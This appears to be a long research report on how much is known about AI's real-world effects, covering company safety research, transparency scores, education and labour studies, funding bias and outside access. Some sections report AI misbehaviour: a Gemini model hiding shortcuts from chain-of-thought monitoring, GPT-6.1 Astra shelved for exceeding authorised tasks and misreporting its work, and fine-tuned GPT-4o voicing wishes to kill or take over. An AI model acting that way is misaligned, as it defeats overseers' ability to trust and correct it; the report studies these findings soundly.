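Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort the safety papers into eight categories. The companies' work was concentrated in two, both mostly concerned with models before release: alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend, and testing and evaluation. The companies consistently gave low priority to effects after release. Research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, was much more prominent at universities.

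To see who was studying the effects of models in use, they also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to eight risky subjects. The companies had published the equivalent of 67 papers on these subjects, or 4% of their generative AI papers, and the universities 217, or 6% of theirs.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
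| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 28 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The gap between companies and universities is widest in medicine and misinformation. It nearly disappears for accuracy, where customers notice errors and complain about them. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

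The search probably missed a good deal of relevant work. Its only medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper about patients asking a chatbot about their symptoms unless one of those terms appeared in the title or abstract. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Some of the testing research also concerns models in use. When they used two language models to check, the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% of the testing papers, with little difference between companies and universities.

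The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that hardly anyone studies effects after release than to the claim that companies neglect them more than others do. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts hypothetical catastrophes ahead of present harms. Commercial incentives could well explain the companies' 4%, but universities do not sell chatbots, so their figure of only 6% is more likely due to a lack of access to real conversations.

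### What developers no longer disclose

By Stanford HAI's count, four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code, while the developers of 80 withheld it. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in number. Training code is the program that turns data and an untrained network into a finished model. Without it, outsiders can't repeat the training to check, for example, whether a new method made a model more honest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing training dataset size and training time for several of their largest models.

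The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Foundation models, such as large language models, are models that developers can adapt to many uses. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure.

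Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use and effects after release. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how far its training data overlap with the questions used to test the model. No company did so adequately, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

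The scores were based on a report about each company's flagship model. Seven companies filled in their own. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the report from public documents with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Finally, the companies could object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

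The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025. They altered 36 and replaced the other 55. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities vaguely, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities that its training had specifically aimed to improve. The set of companies also changed. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the index covered for the first time, the average would have been about 46. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, half as many as in 2024. They averaged 54, compared with 25 for the other six, perhaps because companies that care about disclosure are more willing to take part, or because a company can put information in its own report that it has not published elsewhere.

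Some of the decline is real, however. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Changes in rank are also informative, because a stricter test applies to every company. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

Companies disclosed especially little about what happens after release. In Stanford HAI's breakdown, they earned on average 25% of the available points for data on usage and 29% for information on who uses their models and in which products. They averaged 32% on risks and 40% on capabilities. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can evidently meet nearly all of the criteria and stay in business. But the index measures disclosure, so IBM's score does not mean that its model is the safest. Anthropic, Google,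 Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which build many of the most widely used models, all scored between 31 and 46.

### Education: many papers, few strong tests

Research on AI in schools and universities shows that a large literature can contain little evidence about effects. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52, about 3%, offered strong evidence of cause and effect, either from randomised trials or from studies with another credible comparison group.

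The other papers can still be useful, since many of them describe how people use AI and were not designed to measure its effects. The selection was also strict. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were trials or similar studies. A language model helped choose 97 of these for human review, and the reviewers accepted 32. The collection is mostly preprints, so it may miss good studies in education journals.

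The evidence is growing quickly from a low base. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 strong studies, none of which tested the effect of AI on students in American schools. Its November update added five that did. Most of the new research still involves university students, who are easier for academics to recruit than children.

Students generally seem to learn more when they ask AI to explain than when they ask it to do the work, but neither use helps consistently. In one of the reviewed trials, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without generative AI. The students who had AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and still did a week later. Those who mainly used it to draft their essays wrote better ones, but lost this advantage when they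 later wrote without help. The students chose how to use the AI, so the difference between explaining and drafting may partly reflect differences between the students.

Other trials found no benefit, or some harm. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform in American middle schools and found no significant overall improvement on a later test. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary school teachers in Türkiye an AI tool, which the teachers mostly used to produce teaching materials. These teachers' students became less motivated, though nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had performed below the median.

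Many of the experiments are small. Chen and colleagues studied 24 Canadian programming students, and Gardella and colleagues studied 22 programmers at an American university. A trial that small can detect only a large effect, so "no significant difference" may mean only that there were too few participants. The longest follow-ups that Walker and colleagues describe took place about a week after the experiment. Whether AI helps children learn over several years remains unknown.

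Most of these researchers created their own data by running experiments, so they needed students and a chatbot but no access to a developer's records. Rismanchian and colleagues, however, used records from an online mathematics platform to show that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot and did worse on such problems in supervised tests. Google took part in an eight-week classroom trial of its own Gemini model, so some of the evidence comes from a company that sells the product being tested. The main obstacles to independent trials in education are probably time, staff and schools' permission, and a grant can help with all three.

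### Employment: the records are somewhere else

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI to a whole labour market, so they depend on employment records, which AI developers do not hold. Two well-known studies from 2025 used different records and reached different conclusions.

Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours through 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

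Both findings could be right. Young people looking for a first job may suffer while average earnings in an occupation barely move, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones. Both datasets also have weaknesses. ADP's records cover only its customers and do not show which workers use AI, so the Stanford economists had to infer exposure from the tasks in each occupation. The Danish survey asked workers whether they used chatbots, but relied on them to report their use accurately.

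Developers could help fill this gap, because their logs record which tasks people give to a model. The Stanford economists used Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude, and found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where users mostly handed tasks to the model instead of working through them with it. They could make that distinction only because Anthropic had chosen to publish the figures.

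Employers know more than anyone about why they hired or rejected someone, but few seem to regard job losses as their problem. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 16% of respondents considered worker displacement a relevant risk of AI, down from 20% the year before. Only 11% said their organisation was doing anything to reduce it.

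## Can evidence from the companies be relied on?

The evidence that AI companies publish deserves to be taken seriously, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests in a model's system card once the model is on sale. But published evidence is a poor guide to what the companies have decided not to study or not to publish, and outsiders have no way to repeat a study that a company never announced.

A company's interests can shape evidence through the questions researchers ask, how they design their studies, whether the results are published, and researchers' dependence on the company for money or access. None of these requires anyone to falsify a result. Nobody has measured their combined effect in AI, but medical researchers have spent about 25 years measuring how company funding affects drug trials.

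### Company money in medical research

The best summary of that work is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues. They found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

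The reviewers pooled the findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common among sponsored studies. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
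| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | Not given |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 | Not given |

The row on harms is the closest to AI safety, but it has the weakest evidence. Its interval runs from well below 1 to well above 1, so the data can't show whether sponsored studies understate side effects.

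The sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others in assigning patients at random and following them up, and more rigorous in blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something standard checklists do not detect.

The choice of comparison may be part of it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can leave a doctor unable to tell whether a competitor's drug works better.

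Companies probably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. That alone would push the ratio above 1, so some of the difference may not be bias. The reviewers' search also ended in 2015. One reviewer, Lisa Bero, spoke of "definitive evidence" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), which is stronger than the review's own ratings of moderate and low.

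The pattern also varies between fields. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of whether industry sponsorship is associated with positive outcomes. Five found an association and six did not. In nutrition the effect looks larger. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

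### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI. Reviewers could calculate it because medicine has thousands of trials with declared sponsors and similar outcomes. When a developer tests an unreleased AI model, there is usually no independent test to compare the results with.

In some ways company evidence should be more trustworthy in AI than in medicine. A drug trial can take years to repeat, but an outsider can often rerun a public benchmark in a day, so a company that inflates its score risks quick embarrassment. Developers also need accurate tests for their own use, since customers will leave if a model deletes their files. But drug companies have to submit trial results to a regulator before they can sell a drug, while AI developers still choose most of their own tests.

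*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) draws a harsher comparison with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as the public began to hear that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies bought full-page advertisements in more than 400 American newspapers and promised to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which reported in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was sound science, but most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The people in charge of the funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous.

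The two brothers argue that technology companies reacted similarly when public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. The companies paid for ethics research, sponsored conferences and helped found bodies such as the Partnership on AI, which some of its non-corporate members later dismissed as a way of giving the companies legitimacy.

The comparison annoyed many academics. Mohamed Abdalla told the *New Statesman* that one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" (Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*). The brothers do not claim that technology companies distort research on purpose, because there is no archive of internal documents like the one that lawsuits forced into the open, which showed historians what tobacco executives intended. They also accept that most people consider technology a net benefit, and that its harms are much harder to trace than a death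 from lung cancer. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which is a good reason to discount some of the rhetoric.

I think the tobacco case still supports a narrower point, that a funder can distort a whole field without having to corrupt individual papers. The tobacco council did this by paying generously for research on neighbouring questions. To know whether AI companies do anything similar, we need evidence about the companies themselves.

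### Which questions researchers ask

Food research shows how a sponsor can shift attention. Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the industry-sponsored projects they studied dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity, and only 10% dealt with highly processed food. Even if every project was honest, the public would still have learned more from them about physical activity than about highly processed food.

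The nearest case in AI concerns OpenAI's economists, who study how AI affects work. In 2025 *WIRED* reported that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team, including Tom Cunningham's in September. His parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head reports to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

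OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but, as the leading actor in AI, was also expected to "build the solutions".

*WIRED* relied on four unnamed people, and Cunningham declined to comment. Without a named study that OpenAI blocked, outsiders have little to check. Still, Kwon's reply doesn't really contradict the complaint. A company that wants to present a solution with each problem will be slow to publish on problems that have none, which may include large job losses.

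Some of the reluctance may come more from caution about publicity than from a wish to hide harm. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 because he found the constraints on publishing too tight. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on all the topics he cared about.

### How researchers design their studies

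The best-documented dispute about study design comes from social media. Before the 2020 American election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over the content of the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data.

In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users for three months. These users saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not change significantly. When *Science* published the paper in July 2023, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented it and its companion studies as further evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful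 polarisation.

In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data, they estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds had fallen by roughly a quarter. The people who kept the usual feed in the experiment had therefore seen less misinformation than Facebook users normally do. A reader of the original paper could easily have concluded that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, but the experiment had not tested this.

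Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned the results might differ at another time or with another algorithm. Facebook had also publicly acknowledged some of the emergency changes in 2020. I think the experiment is still a sound comparison of two feeds in one unusual autumn. Its weakness was that the company under study controlled one of the feeds and could alter it during the experiment.

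Developers of language models have even more control, because they design both the model and the test. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Six days later it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests its staff had built after training, and how its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, related to training. This matters because a model that has met similar situations in training may pass the test and still behave badly elsewhere. The revised card also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but the card gave customers who read it in the first week less reason to be cautious.

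### What companies publish

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former researchers. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, as summarised in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

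Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. If DeepMind keeps a new training method to itself for six months, competitors lose more than the public does. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A hospital or school choosing a model needs those findings. Google had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, a rival. If companies avoid criticising each other for fear of retaliation, some of the people best equipped to find faults in a frontier model will stay quiet about them.

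DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its teams could still publish and contribute to wider research after its changes. A person close to the company said DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication.

That spring Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a six-page model card, its name for a system card. In August a group of British lawmakers wrote to the company to complain that this broke a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Fortune (2025), they objected to the lack of detail about outside testing and to Google's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind said it stood by its testing and reporting, and in April it had told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before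 release. Both sides may be right, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still tell the public little about it.

In an earlier case from December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her for resisting its attempt to suppress the work. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper overlooked relevant research. The same month, leaked documents showed that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" about its technology.

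### Who depends on the companies

Academics are supposed to be a check on the companies, but many have taken money from them. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of those who had written at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 33 had published enough about their funding to be classified. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The number rose to 32 when jobs, internships and student fellowships were also counted.

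The often-quoted 58% is less striking than it looks. The true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, because another 16 ethics researchers had not published enough to classify. A single early-career award counts as much as a current grant. The share was also 58% among all AI researchers whose funding was known, so there is no sign in the data that companies singled out ethicists. Still, at these four universities, it would be hard to find an expert on AI ethics who has never had a financial tie to the industry.

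Google has said that its work with universities is "not driven by policy influence in any way". A former employee in its policy and public relations department disputed this and described personally using a professor to influence policy. In 2017, when a nonprofit criticised Google's payments to academics, the company replied that the nonprofit's own money came from Oracle, a competitor. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that, by replying this way, Google assumed that funding does affect research.

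Disclosure of industry ties would help readers judge for themselves, but it is patchy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by Bommasani and colleagues that called for basing AI policy on evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not mention.

AI papers with company funding also tend to be cited more. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. Papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations with company funding, 44 with only public or non-profit funding, and 10 with no declared funding.

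These figures don't show that company money makes a paper influential, because companies can choose to support groups that are already successful. The correlation between funding and citations was also weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues write that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, because its authors cite other company-funded papers more than average. But authors with public funding, and authors with no funding, favored papers from their own group even more. The study ends in 2022 and did not examine whether company-funded papers reach more favorable conclusions, which is what the medical reviews measured.

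Access to data may create a stronger dependence than money does. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the Meta election project as its independent rapporteur. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that it should not be a model for the future because the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta had decided that the project would exist, and the academics relied on its staff to tell them what data it held. Even an honest researcher in that position may never learn which question would have been most revealing. Public bodies can be in a similar position, since company credits help support even the UK AI Biosecurity Lab.

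### When companies publish bad news

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. On October 13, 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. The company had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading its reasoning would have wrongly thought that it had improved.

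Outsiders could not have discovered this, because they don't see training runs. The finding is also useful to developers other than Google, because reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to monitor a model. They now have a measured example of how a developer can accidentally make that method ineffective.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped a model because of its own tests. It confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than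 its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task that people had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is strong evidence against the idea that company testing is only for show. OpenAI presumably lost revenue, and customers might not have noticed such faults for months. But the decision does not show how the company sets its standard for release, or how narrowly the models it did release met that standard.

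Some disclosures also hurt a company less than they seem to. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules. This serious warning helps governments prepare, but it also shows customers that the model is extremely capable. A report that a model deceives its users has no such commercial benefit, so it is stronger evidence of a company's candour.

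Even a candid disclosure can't show what share of its bad results a company publishes. Suppose a company runs 40 safety studies and half of them turn out badly. It publishes 15 of the 20 good results and five of the 20 bad ones. Readers see 20 studies, a quarter of them unfavorable, and conclude that the company is fairly open. They would see the same thing if it had run only 20 studies, found problems in five and published everything.

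Medicine has a partial remedy in public registers, where researchers list a trial before it begins so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI companies have no comparable register for their internal tests, and their average transparency score fell in 2025. Outsiders can treat a fault that a company publishes as real, but until they can count the studies it started, they can't be reassured when it publishes none.

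### Do other funders have biases of their own?

Publicly funded research can also come under pressure. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that tobacco companies, besides funding friendly research, worked with elected politicians to cut off federal money for Stanton Glantz, an American scientist who opposed them. A government that wants AI companies to build data centres in its territory might lose interest in research that could embarrass them, even if they don't lobby. An official whose department has just bought a chatbot for every employee has a reason to hope that it works. Military funders have interests too, and Gebru told VentureBeat in 2020 that AI research needed alternatives to both corporate and military money.

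Philanthropic funding can bias research in the opposite direction from company funding. A charity that funds AI safety because it fears catastrophe may favor applicants who share that fear, and those applicants have little incentive to find that a risk is small. Open Philanthropy supported many of the safety papers counted earlier, so this bias is a real possibility, though nobody has compared those papers' conclusions with those of other papers. Some philanthropic money also comes from the industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

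Nobody has measured the bias of public or philanthropic funders in AI any better than that of companies, so the case for public money can't rest on its neutrality. But public money can add a funder with different interests. If a developer, a government institute and a charity worried about AI all find that the same safeguard fails, it is hard to blame the result on any of their motives. At present, developers run most pre-release tests with no outside check.

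## What can outside researchers find out, and what access do they need?

Outside researchers can find serious faults in a language model even if they can't afford to train one, but different questions require different kinds of access. Before paying for a study, a funder needs to know what access it needs and whether the researchers can get it.

### From a chat window to the company's records

The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from most to least widely available. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Some developers sell it as a service, so customers can change a model's behaviour without seeing its parameters.

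| Access | What a researcher can do | What it could reveal about a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Use the finished product as customers do | How it answers a patient who types half a sentence |
| API | Send thousands of automated queries under controlled settings | Whether its advice changes when only the wording does |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether a hospital could make it less safe by adapting it |
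| Open weights | Read and alter its activations, and keep a copy that never changes | Why its mistakes cluster in long conversations |
| Internal versions | Test unreleased models and copies saved during training | When a fault appeared, and whether a safeguard removed it or hid it |
| Training data | Search the text the model learned from | Whether that text included the test questions |
| Usage records | Analyse real conversations | How often people receive dangerous advice |

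Researchers may have deep access of one kind and none of another. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can record every activation in it without learning how people use it. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, although the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models.

Researchers can test a model more precisely through an API than through public chat, but they are often testing something other than the product. A company may add hidden instructions, safety filters, web search or a memory of earlier chats to its app, and an experiment through the API usually misses them. The model can also change without notice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model in July 2026 under the label "chat-latest". OpenAI can attach that label to a different model at any time, so nobody can be sure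 of repeating the experiment on the same model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how much outsiders can discover through fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when asked unrelated questions, it also sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world.

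Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code. It also did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and the apparent deceit probably matters.

The headline figure of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still alarming for a model whose training examples contained nothing about violence.

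OpenAI's researchers soon reproduced the result and found a likely mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

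They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that had become more active, and found one that seemed to represent a toxic character. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to misbehave, and when they weakened it in the misaligned versions, the misbehaviour subsided. Further training on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

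Outsiders could not have done the second half of this work on GPT-4o because they can't see its activations, but they can do similar work on open-weight models. For instance, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

The effect is less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. A team that could afford to test only small models might well have dismissed the effect as a fluke.

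Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open-weight models during fine-tuning and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI doesn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, so they had to reduce its learning rate instead, which controls how far each example shifts the model. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

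Seven runs is a small sample, and the scores came from a language model whose ratings matched a second model's only moderately. None of these experiments shows how the frontier models of late 2026 would react. But a study that began with a few thousand examples and a commercial service led to a warning for anyone who adapts a model and to a practical remedy.

### Chatbots as medical advisers

Other questions require people more than computing power. In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether language models help the public decide what to do about medical symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The 1,298 participants had to identify the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally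 relied on, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

When tested alone, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases. Hua and colleagues report that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right next step just over 56% of the time, and people using them did so about 44% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People with a chatbot made no better decisions than the control group.

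University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often did not know which details the model needed and received replies that mixed good and bad advice. This helps explain the 60-point drop in naming the condition. But even when the models had the whole scenario, they were wrong about the next step in more than 40% of cases, so better communication would not have prevented every error.

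An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* finds the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote those queries. This is a fair criticism of the 60-point drop, but it does not apply to the comparison with the control group, which matters more to a patient choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. A more serious weakness is that participants acted out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms differently.

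The models were also nearly two years old when the trial came out. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* lists them as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from spring 2024. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, but still good evidence that a benchmark score can't replace a test with users.

Later studies have tested parts of the problem without repeating the whole trial. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. In one, the patient blames vomiting on food poisoning, then mentions a skipped insulin injection. Across three models, nine of 12 opening replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, no opening reply did so. They ran each case only once per model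 in each condition, so the numbers are rough, but the fault had clearly not disappeared by July 2026, and part of it looked easy to fix.

People with medical training may benefit more from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a trial with 46 doctors, also found a benefit, but the doctors trusted the model even when it was wrong. Neither trial tested members of the public using a chatbot alone.

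The closest thing to a direct replication concerns a different study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people how urgently to see a doctor, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from outside the company and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

That percentage rests on four case descriptions in 16 variants each, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The test had also forced the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. The researchers gave six other models the basic versions of the four cases. With the original format, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a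 patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%, but in every one of those failures the model advised seeking care the same day, which counted as too slow. When they kept the patient's words but required a single letter, the figure was 21%.

The rate evidently depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the question. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not determine whether ChatGPT Health itself is dangerous. They had API access to six frontier models but could not get an ordinary user account for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work.

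### How far open models and falling costs close the gap

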